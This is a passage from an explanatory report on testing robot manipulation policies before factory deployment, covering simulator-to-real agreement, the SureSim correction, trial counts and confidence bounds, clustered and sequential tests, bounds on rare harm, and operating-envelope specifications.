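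The team tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks with 20 starting positions each. Scores in the learned simulator correlated strongly with real ones, but on three of the four tasks they tended to be slightly too high, possibly because nothing in such a network enforces physical laws. It may show a mug rising after a grasp that would have missed in reality. For acceptance decisions, a simulator that overestimates success is riskier than one that underestimates it, because it hides failures. The starting positions also came from the range on which the team had trained the simulator, so the agreement may not extend to unfamiliar situations.

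### What makes a simulator more predictive

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators directly. It tests five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. The tests include changes to the images, the layout and the instructions, and the replacement of familiar objects with new ones. The table gives the Spearman correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change, and the average MMRV.

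| Simulator | Images | Layout | Instructions | New objects | Average | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

The averages hide large differences between test conditions. When the instructions changed, VLA-Arena ranked the policies in exactly the same order as the tests on real robots, but its ranking under changed lighting and blurred images had no correlation with the real one. Despite its respectable average, VLA-Arena would therefore be little help to a factory with a glare problem in choosing a policy.

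Small differences in the table may be noise. REALM's 0.90 for layout reflects a single swap in rank between two policies, and its MMRV of 0.008 for that condition implies that their real success rates differed by only about two percentage points. Each rate comes from five real rollouts on each of nine tasks, so one more success would raise it by about the same amount.

The researchers also examined which changes did the most damage. For each policy they calculated

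sensitivity = (best rate − rate under this change) / (best rate − worst rate),

where the best and worst rates are taken over the kinds of change tested. The least damaging change scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1. On the real robot, new objects averaged 1.00, layout 0.68, instructions 0.24 and images 0.01. REALM gave the same order. In VLA-Arena, layout scored 1.00 and new objects only 0.30, so an integrator who planned site tests from VLA-Arena's results might spend days moving parts around and too little time on the new part due next month.

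Fine-tuning the policies on a few demonstrations from REALM improved the agreement between simulated and real results. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and MMRV halved to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator matched the real pattern of sensitivities less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks. Fine-tuning also means that a deployer is simulating an adapted version of the policy, which may fail differently from the version on the robot.

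### Why correlation is not calibration

For one task, the same researchers replaced a simulated banana with a carrot, a cucumber and three other objects in turn. Success rates changed, but the policies ranked in the same order. The correlation between simulated and real results can therefore stay high even when the simulated success rates change. Calibration is a stricter requirement because simulated success rates must match real ones. The invented figures below show the difference.

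| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Real success at site 1 | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Real success at site 2 | 20% | 30% | 40% |

At both sites the Pearson and Spearman correlations are exactly 1 and MMRV is 0, because adding the same number of points to every rate does not change them. Both sites would rightly choose policy C, but at 600 picks a shift it would fail about 30 times at the first site and 360 times at the second. Knowing that C is the best of the three is enough to choose it for trials, but a site needs to know C's success rate there before accepting it.

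Simulator error has to be measured on the task in question because it varies too much for a fixed allowance to correct. Scores from the reconstructed workspace in DREAM were mostly 7 to 14 points too low, while those from the learned video simulator tended to be too high. Even within X2Real, where the policy and the simulator stayed the same, the simulated score was 20 points too low for the spoon and 70 points too low for the glasses.

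### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method for this called SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Astronomers, for example, can combine a small set of galaxies that people have classified with a much larger set classified by a computer. In SureSim, real trials are the trusted measurements and simulated trials are the predictions. The procedure has five steps:

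1. Define the conditions of interest and draw *n* + *N* cases from them at random. A case could be a particular part, in a particular position, under a particular light.
2. Build a simulated copy of each case and run the policy in it. The simulated score for case *i* is *f*_i, between 0 and 1.
3. Choose *n* of the cases at random, set them up on the real robot and run the policy again. The real score is *Y*_i.
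4. Calculate the average of *Y*_i − *f*_i over these *n* pairs. This average, the rectifier, estimates how far the simulator is off.
5. Add the rectifier to the average simulated score over all *n* + *N* cases.

As a formula, the estimate of the policy's real average score is

*μ* = (1/*n*) Σ_paired (*Y*_i − *f*_i) + (1/(*n* + *N*)) Σ_all *f*_i.

On average, the first term equals the real mean minus the simulated mean, and the second equals the simulated mean. The simulated means cancel, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is, although a worse simulator makes it less precise. Badithela and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval, a range that contains the true average with a chosen probability.

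Suppose the tray-packing policy has an average score of 0.90 across thousands of simulated picks. The factory runs 40 of these cases on the real arm, where the policy averages 0.75, compared with 0.88 for the same 40 cases in simulation. The rectifier is 0.75 − 0.88 = −0.13, and the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.13 = 0.77. This is slightly above the real average of 0.75 because the 40 cases were a little harder than average in simulation. For a shift of 600 picks, the corrected estimate implies 138 failures, whereas the factory might have planned for 60 without the paired trials.

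The correction also removes errors that the simulator's builders introduce. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize the policy's performance in simulation, which would inflate the score in an ordinary benchmark. SureSim's rectifier subtracts the excess because the adjustment also inflates the paired simulated scores.

### When simulation saves real trials

The method is useful only if it needs fewer real trials than testing on the robot alone. Badithela and colleagues trained a diffusion policy, which generates actions from noise, to pick up a tomato, then tested it on new objects. They also tested π0 after fine-tuning it on seven objects. In each experiment, they ran 60 paired evaluations and calculated how many real evaluations would give an equally narrow confidence interval without simulation.

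| Test | Average real score | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, new objects | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The two variances explain the savings. Real trials alone leave an uncertainty that depends on how much the real scores vary. With plenty of simulation, the remaining uncertainty depends mainly on how much the differences *Y* − *f* vary. Their variance is

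Var(*Y* − *f*) = *σ*_Y² + *σ*_f² − 2*ρσ*_Y*σ*_f,

where *σ*_Y and *σ*_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and *ρ* is the correlation between them. This is smaller than *σ*_Y² only if *ρ* is greater than *σ*_f/(2*σ*_Y). If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

This correlation is much harder to achieve than the one between policies' average scores, because the simulator must predict which individual cases a single policy will handle well. A simulator could rank five policies perfectly and still fail to predict this.

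The last row of the table is the most relevant to a factory. π0 nearly always succeeded from the three easier positions, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and simulation saved no real-robot trials. An integrator trying to show that a policy succeeds 98% of the time may face the same problem. Simulation would help only if it could identify the few cases where the real robot fails.

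The other savings also depended on favourable scoring. The real robot received partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. For the diffusion policy, the researchers averaged each real score over five starting positions, so 60 paired evaluations took 300 physical attempts, and they averaged each simulated score over 100 attempts. They warn that pairing single attempts scored as success or failure would be unlikely to give a high correlation, because chance affects each attempt too much. A factory that counts a pick as done or not done should therefore expect a smaller saving.

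Running more simulations does not remove the need for real trials. SureSim's confidence interval for π0 had almost stopped shrinking after 500 additional simulations, and a check with up to 50,000 showed that it levelled off. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, and only more real trials or a better simulator could reduce it.

### Why the pairs must match the site

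The guarantee holds only if the paired cases are a random sample of the conditions the estimate is meant to cover. Suppose the simulator overestimates the success rate by 5 percentage points in ordinary light and by 30 points in low sun, and a third of picks happen in low sun. The average error is then about 13 points, as in the example above. If the engineers run all 40 real trials in the morning, they will find an error of about 5 points and estimate the success rate at 0.85 instead of 0.77. The confidence interval would not reflect this mistake, because it accounts only for random variation among morning cases.

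The vendor could pair its simulator with hundreds of trials in its own laboratory, and the resulting estimate would be valid for that laboratory. It may not apply to the factory, where different parts, gripper and light may change both the success rate and the simulator's error.

The simulated cases have to match the site too. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took additional simulated objects from a digital collection. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.825 on the real objects, 0.820 on their simulated copies and 0.772 on the additional simulated objects, so the formula gives about 0.825 − 0.820 + 0.772 = 0.777. If the additional objects are harder than the real ones, this figure is too low for the real ones. For the tray-packing cell, the simulated parts should therefore come from the factory's order list, in the proportions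 it packs them.

### Shared tests on real robots

When a laboratory tests its own policy in-house, it chooses the objects, the lighting and the definition of success. Shared tests on real robots take some of those choices away from the developer. The oldest kind is the competition, such as the Amazon Picking Challenge, in which all entrants face the same conditions. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that competitions are expensive for organisers and entrants and are rarely held more than once a year.

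RoboArena spreads real-robot testing among many evaluators, who compare policies in pairs on a common hardware set-up called DROID, which has a Franka robot arm and specified cameras. A person resets the scene, runs the policies and judges the results. AutoEval also tests policies on real robots, but uses trained models instead of a person to reset the scene and detect success. According to Jangir and colleagues, it supports only five tasks in three fixed scenes.

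Such tests have real friction, reflections and delays, so they avoid the simulator errors described above. They can also include more attempts than a single laboratory would usually run, which is how *MolmoSpaces* could draw on 752 real picks. A vendor's claim that its policy is better than a rival's is more credible if independent evaluators have run both on the same hardware.

However, a ranking from paired comparisons does not give a success rate. Jangir and colleagues demonstrate a common way to calculate one in RobotArena ∞, which uses simulated scenes despite the similar name. People watched two policies attempt the same task and chose the better one, and the researchers combined more than 8,500 such judgements into a ranking of six VLAs. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength *θ* and sets the probability that people prefer policy *i* to policy *j* at

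*θ*_i / (*θ*_i + *θ*_j).

Doubling every *θ* leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the strengths are only relative. The calculation also excludes ties. A policy could rank first because it succeeds almost every time, or because it fails slightly less often than five poor ones.

RoboArena's evaluators also record partial success, which indicates how well a policy performs, but only in the scenes they set up. The policies they test were fine-tuned on DROID data, whereas the tray-packing vendor fine-tuned its policy on demonstrations of the factory's job. Even if both started from the same VLA, they now have different weaknesses. The gripper, cameras and parts also differ, and no evaluator has tested the arm beside the factory's walkway. A high rank in the table is a reason to invite that vendor to a trial, but the factory still has to run the policy on its own parts.

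## How many trials a reliability claim needs

The factory has to decide how many picks to test before it lets the arm run beside the walkway. Evaluations of robot arms often stop after 10 to 60 trials (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Binary Success*). A perfect score in ten trials is compatible with a failure rate of three in ten, and even a perfect score in 60 is compatible with a rate of one in 17.

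### From a count to a bound

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and that no attempt affects another. The probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* attempts is then

P(*k* failures) = C(*n*, *k*) (1 − *p*)^*k* *p*^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts fail. For a run without failures, this reduces to *p*^*n*.

A policy that succeeds in 20 of 20 attempts has an observed success rate of 100%, but a policy with a true success rate of *p* = 0.9 would do the same about 12% of the time, so 0.9 can't be ruled out. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower bound is the value of *p* at which 20 straight successes have a 2.5% chance of occurring. Solving *p*^20 = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.025^(1/20) = 0.832. The strongest claim these trials support is therefore a success rate of at least 83.2%.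 At that rate, the tray-packing cell would have 101 failed picks in a shift of 600.

A factory that needs only a lower bound on the success rate can put the whole 5% at the lower end. The equation becomes *p*^20 = 0.05, and the one-sided bound is 86.1%. Since the same data give two different lower bounds, a vendor who quotes one should say whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

Let *q* = 1 − *p* be the failure rate. With no failures in *n* attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on *q* satisfies (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = −3.00, and for small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For a hundred picks without a failure, the upper bound is about 3%, and for a thousand it is about 0.3%.

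### Choosing the length of a test

Engineers can also start from the claim and calculate how many trials it needs. If the plan allows up to *c* failures, they find the smallest number of trials, *n*, at which a policy that just misses the target would pass at most 5% of the time. The table shows the results.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
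| At least 97% success | 99 trials | 157 trials | 208 trials |
| At least 99% success | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |
| At least 99.9% success | 2,995 trials | 4,742 trials | 6,294 trials |

The tray-packing arm makes 299 picks in half a shift and 2,995 in five shifts. Running that many trials is practical for a machine that repeats a short task, but much less so for a humanoid that takes ten minutes to make a bed.

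This kind of test protects the buyer but can reject an honest vendor's policy. A policy that really succeeds 97% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 99 picks without a failure, so it would nearly always fail a test of its own advertised rate. To pass comfortably, a policy's success rate has to be well above the rate being tested. A policy that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-pick test for 99%, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. A longer test costs more but rejects fewer good policies. Under the 628-pick plan, which allows two failures, those chances rise to 39% and 97%.

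The factory may care more about how many people it needs on call than about passing a threshold. To estimate this, it can count failed picks during a supervised shift. If 18 of 600 picks fail, the two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate is about 1.8 to 4.7%, or 11 to 28 failed picks a shift. Pairing these picks with simulated ones, as in SureSim, would probably narrow the interval only a little.

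### When trials are not independent

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but in a real test they come in clusters that share conditions. Fifty picks of the same part share its shape and shine. An operator tends to refill the tote the same way each time. Picks on the same day share the weather and the condition of the gripper pads, and picks in the same building share its lighting and network.

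Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size,

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of attempts in each cluster. The intraclass correlation *ρ* is 0 if attempts in the same cluster resemble each other no more than any others do, and 1 if all attempts in a cluster end the same way. With *ρ* = 1, the effective sample size is simply the number of clusters.

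Robot tests can come close to that extreme. In Zhou and colleagues' test with moved objects, π0.5 nearly always completed four of the ten Goal tasks and never completed the other six, so *ρ* is about 0.9. Fifty attempts at each of the ten tasks make 500 rollouts, but for predicting success on an eleventh task they provide about as much information as 11 independent rollouts.

Suppose the tray-packing cell completes 600 picks without a failure, 50 for each of 12 kinds of part. If the picks were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.5%, or three failed picks a shift. With a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 102 and the bound rises to roughly 3%, or 18 failed picks a shift, so a shift without failures would not prove that the policy beats the vendor's 97%.

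Which clusters matter depends on the claim. If the factory will only pack these 12 parts in this cell, it has already sampled every part, so differences between parts hardly matter. The remaining concern is the small number of days tested. If the factory expects new parts each month, the number of different parts tested is closer to the true sample size than the number of trials. If a company wants to install the cell at ten more factories, it has a sample of only one factory.

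In *RoboPSer*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained policies for robot hands to spin pen-like objects between the fingers and ran 50 trials of each of ten tasks. On six tasks, all 50 trials succeeded, which supports a lower bound of 92.9% on the success rate. On another, 49 succeeded, which gives a confidence interval of 89.4% to 99.9%. The average success rate across tasks was 98%. These counts are good evidence that these hands can repeat these tasks, and the researchers also published video of every trial.

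But nine of the ten tasks used the same model of hand, and the trials began from states within each policy's intended range. With new objects, selected policies succeeded only partially until Liu and colleagues trained them with 250 to 500 more practice rollouts for each variant. More trials with the original pens would not have revealed this. If the tray-packing cell has time for 300 test picks, the factory will usually learn more from ten picks of each of 30 parts, spread over several days, than from 300 picks of one part in an afternoon.

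### Two company results from 2026

Google did not disclose the number of attempts behind the 96% in the Mercedes-Benz trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5, so the table shows what that rate would mean for four possible numbers of attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. The last column applies the interval to a shift of 600 picks.

| Successes | 95% interval | Failures per 600 picks |
|---|---|---|
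| 24 of 25 | 79.6 to 99.9% | 1 to 122 |
| 48 of 50 | 86.3 to 99.5% | 3 to 82 |
| 192 of 200 | 92.3 to 98.3% | 10 to 46 |
| 960 of 1,000 | 94.6 to 97.1% | 17 to 32 |

A plant manager could use the last row, but not the first, to decide how to staff a line. Even with 1,000 attempts, the problem of clusters would remain, because the trial covered one kind of job at two plants. The figure also applies to two models working together. According to Gasgoo, a separate reasoning model handled the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, so a change to either could alter the result.

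Google DeepMind also tested the new model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory and, according to 凤凰网, reported success rates 30 to 100% higher than before, depending on the type of task. A relative gain does not show what the success rate is. A rate that doubled may have risen from 20% to 40% or from 48% to 96%, and only the policy that reached 96% would be worth a trial in a factory.

Research papers often omit trial counts too. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands with learned control and found the number of trials behind the reported rates in only 70. Definitions of success also varied. One paper on grasping required the hand to hold the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation.

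Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, did release counts for its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. Its founder, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and run the robot there without new training. The robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

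腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, that there was no partial credit, and that a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. Figure used one fixed version of the model for each task. It had trained the robot on the three chores in other places, so the unfamiliar elements were the homes and the objects.

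If the 420 trials were independent, the interval would run from about 52 to 61%. But each home had 14 trials on average, and a narrow bedroom or a low sofa can cause several trials in the same home to fail. With a within-home correlation of *ρ* = 0.2, the effective sample size is 117 and the interval widens to about 47 to 65%. If every trial in a home ended the same way, the effective sample size would be 30, the number of homes, and the interval would be roughly 37 to 75%. Figure could settle which interval is right by publishing the results for each home. None of these intervals accounts for the fact that rented homes in one region are not a random sample of homes in general.

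The comparison with a second model is more reliable. Figure trained this model with the same design and the same data on the three chores, but without pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour, and it succeeded 9% of the time. Even if each home counted as a single trial, the 47-point gap would be more than four times its standard error. Pretraining clearly helped, but the exact success rate in the next unfamiliar home remains uncertain.

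Equally skilful robots can have very different success rates if one is scored on single objects and the other on whole chores. A robot that puts away each toy with a probability of 96%, independently of the rest, clears a room of 14 toys in 0.96^14, or about 56%, of attempts.

### Blind tests and the problem of stopping early

The people who run a comparison of two policies can also bias it. Whoever resets the scene may place the part a little more favourably for the policy they expect to win, or judge a doubtful case in its favour. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, published in 2025 by Barreiros and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, set a better standard. Its tests on real robots were blind, so the person at the robot did not know which policy was running. The policies ran in random order, which spreads the effects of a warming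 motor or fading daylight over all of them. Each policy attempted each task 50 times on the real robot.

The team also wrote a scoring sheet for each task in advance, with partial credit for subtasks. This removes the temptation to redefine success after seeing the results. In one paper in Abuelsamen's survey, by contrast, the researchers measured the error when the controller predicted that it had reached the goal, so the measurement depended on the policy being tested.

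Fifty attempts are often too few to tell two policies apart. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed five of the Toyota tasks on real hardware, comparing a pretrained policy with one trained from scratch. When each attempt was scored only as a success or failure, the most efficient of their tests found a difference on only two of the five tasks. An evaluator who finds no difference will be tempted to run a few more trials and test again.

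That habit makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid. Suppose the factory plans 299 picks without failure to show 99% success. One pick fails, so the engineers extend the test to 473 picks, the number required when one failure is allowed. Another fails, and they extend it to 628. Each number is correct for a plan fixed in advance. But a policy whose true success rate is exactly 99%, which should pass 5% of the time, now has three chances and passes 9% of the time, and further extensions raise that figure. Stopping as soon as the score looks good has the same effect, because scores fluctuate at random and the tester has picked a high point.

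The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials and keep to it. Snyder and colleagues offer another, called N-SCORE, which allows the tester to look after every trial. It compares an old policy with a new one in four steps:

1. Choose the acceptable risk of a false conclusion, *α*, for instance 5%, and a maximum number of rounds. Set the evidence *X* to 1.
2. Run each policy once and score both attempts between 0 and 1.
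3. Multiply *X* by 1 + *ξ*(*r*_new − *r*_old), where *r* is the score and *ξ* is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier rounds.
4. If *X* has reached 1/*α*, here 20, stop and conclude that the new policy is better. If the rounds have run out, stop without a conclusion. Otherwise go back to step 2.

With *ξ* held at 0.5, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and a round in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins in a row bring the evidence to 25.6 and end the test. If the new policy loses one round before then, it needs ten wins.

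The method works because *X* behaves like a gambler's stake. If the new policy is no better than the old, the game is fair at best, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most one in 20. This bound covers the whole run, so the tester can check the results as often as they like without weakening the guarantee.

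The reduction in rollouts depends on how they are scored. With partial credit, N-SCORE needed 598 simulated rollouts where the fixed plan used 2,000, or 70% fewer. On real robots it needed 286 instead of 500, or 43% fewer, and found a difference on four of the five tasks. When only success or failure was recorded, the reduction on real robots was 22%.

Partial credit suits a laboratory that wants to know which of two designs is more promising. In the factory, a person still has to come to the tote when the arm lifts a part correctly and then drops it, so the test should use the outcome that costs the factory money. N-SCORE shows only that one policy is better than another and doesn't establish a success rate for either. It also requires independent trials, as Snyder and colleagues stress, so a hundred rounds with the same part are no more informative than in an ordinary test.

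### Rare harm

Failed picks are easy to count because they happen many times a shift. Dropping a steel part on the walkway is rarer. If a shift of 600 picks passes without such a drop, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of three drops per shift on average. For an event that could seriously injure someone, the factory needs a much lower rate, which trials alone cannot realistically establish.

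For events spread over time at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *λT* = 3.00. Showing with 95% confidence that a serious event happens less than once in a million hours therefore requires about three million hours without one. A single cell that runs 2,000 hours a year would take 1,500 years. A thousand such cells would take a year and a half, provided that nobody changed the policy and all the sites were comparable, but people would be working beside the robots during that time, before their safety had been shown.

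Butler and Finelli made the classic statement of this argument, for systems including aircraft control, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who knows only that a system has run for *T* hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving another *T* hours. Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to automated driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

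Before testing begins, engineers already know the arm's mass and top speed, and they may have years of records from similar cells. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with test results, but an optimistic assessor could start by assuming that the robot is reliable. Zhao, Robu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief and the method assumes the worst case consistent with it.

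In a simple form, the assessor has confidence *θ* that the rate of harm is no higher than *a*, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding target *b*. The worst case puts the probability *θ* exactly at *a* and the rest just above *b*, where the danger is hardest to detect. After *T* hours without an event, the confidence that the target is met is at least

*θ*e^(−*aT*) / (*θ*e^(−*aT*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*bT*)).

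Let *b* be one event in a million hours and *a* one in ten million. An assessor who begins with 90% confidence that the event rate is no higher than *a* reaches 95% confidence that it is no higher than *b* after about 830,000 hours instead of three million. One who begins with 50% confidence needs 3.3 million hours, so a weak prior belief does not shorten the testing. Even 830,000 hours is more than 400 years for a single cell, and the assessor still needs good engineering evidence to justify the 90%, because the method cannot replace that evidence.

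A more practical reply is to stop relying on the policy for protection. Suppose that an independent protective stop halts the arm whenever it reaches towards an occupied walkway. Harm then requires two failures at once, and its rate is

rate of dangerous reaches × probability that the stop fails when needed.

If dangerous reaches happen at most once in 100 hours and the stop fails at most once in 10,000 demands, there is at most one harmful event in a million hours. Both rates are practical to test. By the rule of three, the first requires about 300 hours without a dangerous reach. The second requires about 30,000 stops without a failure, which a manufacturer can run on a test bench on behalf of all customers who buy the same device. Because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

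The multiplication is valid only if the stop is no more likely to fail when the policy misbehaves than at other times. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could establish such independence between separately written programs at very low failure rates. Independence is easier to show for a physical protective device, but the factory still has to look for shared causes of failure. If the stop relied on the policy's own camera, for example, the same glare could hide a person from both.

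## Setting the operating envelope from test results

A test result applies to the conditions of the test. If the tray-packing arm fails once in 157 independent picks under the ceiling lamps, the factory has evidence of at least 97% success under those lamps, but no evidence about how the arm performs in low afternoon sun. To use the result, the factory has to write down the conditions the test covered, in a form that staff and software can check while the arm is running.

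### What an entry contains

Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, asks developers of automated vehicles to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. For a factory robot, this means every entry in the envelope needs five parts: a variable, its allowed range, a way to observe it at run time, the evidence for the range, and the response when the variable leaves that range.

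A usable lighting entry would allow illumination of 300 to 900 lux at the tote, name the sensor that measures it, and refer to test picks at 250 and 1,000 lux. It would also state that outside the range the arm parks and the software calls an operator. "Normal factory lighting" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether it holds. Direct sun needs its own entry, or a blind on the window, because a patch of sunlight on one shiny part barely changes the sensor's reading.

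Besides lighting, the envelope should list the parts the robot may handle, with their mass and surface finish, because a new coating can make a part look different from those the policy was trained on. It should also specify the position and angle of each camera relative to the workbench, and the layout of the tote, the tray and anything else in view. Finally, it should state where people may be while the arm moves. The sensor that checks people's positions has to belong to a safety function, which engineers build to a required reliability and keep independent of the policy.

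The remaining entries concern the robot's commands and software. The speed entry includes timing settings, such as how much of each action chunk the robot carries out, because these settings affect the success rate. If the policy runs on a remote server, a network entry sets the maximum delay. A version entry identifies the exact policy, controller and settings that the factory tested.

The operating envelope needs a closed list of allowed instructions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without a defined operating envelope, the risks of general-purpose AI models are intractable to evaluate because the models have so many possible uses. A VLA that accepts any sentence raises the same problem. The factory can avoid it if its software sends only sentences that the engineers have tested.

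### What the driving standards contribute

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out the first edition of PAS 1883, the British vocabulary for ODDs. That edition informed the international standard ISO 34503. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew the 2020 edition in March 2025 and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

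Much of the taxonomy's vocabulary also applies to a factory. Scenery, meaning things that do not move, includes the bench, the guards and the windows. Khastgir groups network connections with weather and light under environmental conditions, and the vehicle's own speed under dynamic elements. But the taxonomy has no heading for objects the machine picks up, so a robot deployer has to add one.

The standards also show how to write limits. Khastgir requires rainfall in millimetres per hour, with the period and area measured, because rain at one spot can be much heavier than the average. One off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park allowed rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour and wind of up to 15 metres per second. Limits can depend on each other. In one of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 miles per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. A checklist cannot easily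 express such a rule, so the specification shows how to write limits as sentences with exceptions. In the tray-packing cell, a similar rule could halve the arm's speed when someone is on the walkway.

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) distinguishes between a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) and its target operational domain, the conditions in the place where it will drive. No ODD will cover everything that happens in a real place, so the standard calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

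A factory can apply the distinction by surveying its site on every shift for a few weeks and comparing the survey with the test conditions. Any condition the tests did not include, such as low sun or oily parts, needs a test or a countermeasure. ISO also recommends testing outside the ODD, which an engineer could do in the cell by covering the light sensor and confirming that the arm parks. The standard does not set requirements for monitoring each condition or describe the basic test procedures, so a deployer has to supply those parts of each entry.

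### Ando's three boundaries

Ando divides the site envelope into spatial, operational and model-cognitive boundaries, all of which can change over time. The robot has to stay inside all three. A warehouse robot crosses its operational boundary if the warehouse software fails to respond and the robot cannot finish its job, even if it collides with nothing. An arm crosses its model-cognitive boundary if it can physically grasp an object but its VLA cannot determine whether the object is prohibited. When a robot crosses any boundary, Ando wants it to restrict its operation, hand over to a person or move to a minimum-risk condition before it does physical harm.

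For the tray-packing cell, the operational boundary suggests adding an entry for whether anyone is available to clear a failed pick, which a purely physical description would miss. Ordinary sensors and logs can cover most spatial and operational conditions, but the model-cognitive boundary is harder to observe, and Ando acknowledges that VLAs may be overconfident outside their competence. His article proposes a framework and reports no new measurements, so a deployer still has to find suitable variables and limits.

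*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) examines one possible variable, the distance between the arm's starting pose and the trajectories on which the policy trained. The researchers ran 735 simulated trials in each of three settings and related success to this distance. They measured it relative to the target object, whose exact position was available from the simulator. A factory would have to estimate that position from camera images, and the estimate might be worst in the same conditions where the policy performs poorly. The factory would also need the training demonstrations. The researchers faced this difficulty with another policy, LingBot-VLA, whose training data are undocumented. The tray-packing vendor recorded demonstrations of this job, so the factory can ask for them in the contract.

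### Variables that people may miss

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that people describe a domain in human terms, such as rain, fog and road layout. A neural network receives arrays of numbers and may be sensitive to patterns nobody would think to list. In their example, an image-recognition network labels street art on a building as a bus. They warn that relying too heavily on human descriptions creates false confidence, and that adding detail or training data will "at best" cover a few more cases.

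The benchmarks described earlier give this objection some support. Replacing an object's name with a synonym lowered one policy's score by 51 percentage points, though few factory managers would treat a new word as a change in operating conditions.

Ryan and McDermid propose using the human description for the initial design, then probing the trained network to find where it actually works. Engineers would manage the gaps with protective measures in the wider system, and retrain only if a gap posed a severe risk that they could not reduce more effectively in another way. They are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal model into terms a safety engineer can use, and might have to repeat the work after each retraining.

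Hawkins suggests that developers can start with a coarse description and refine it as operating experience shows where detail matters. For instance, if a camera proves sensitive to a particular kind of light, they can divide the lighting entry into narrower ones. This works when a missing entry leads to a failed pick, but a factory must identify the entries needed to prevent injuries before anyone is hurt.

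*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes that each part of a system have its own operating domain, refined from that of the whole. A factory could likewise keep one envelope for its staff, stated in lux and part numbers, and another for the policy, stated in image brightness, blur or the share of overexposed pixels. Software can calculate these measures from every camera image, but people still choose them, so this only reduces the problem.

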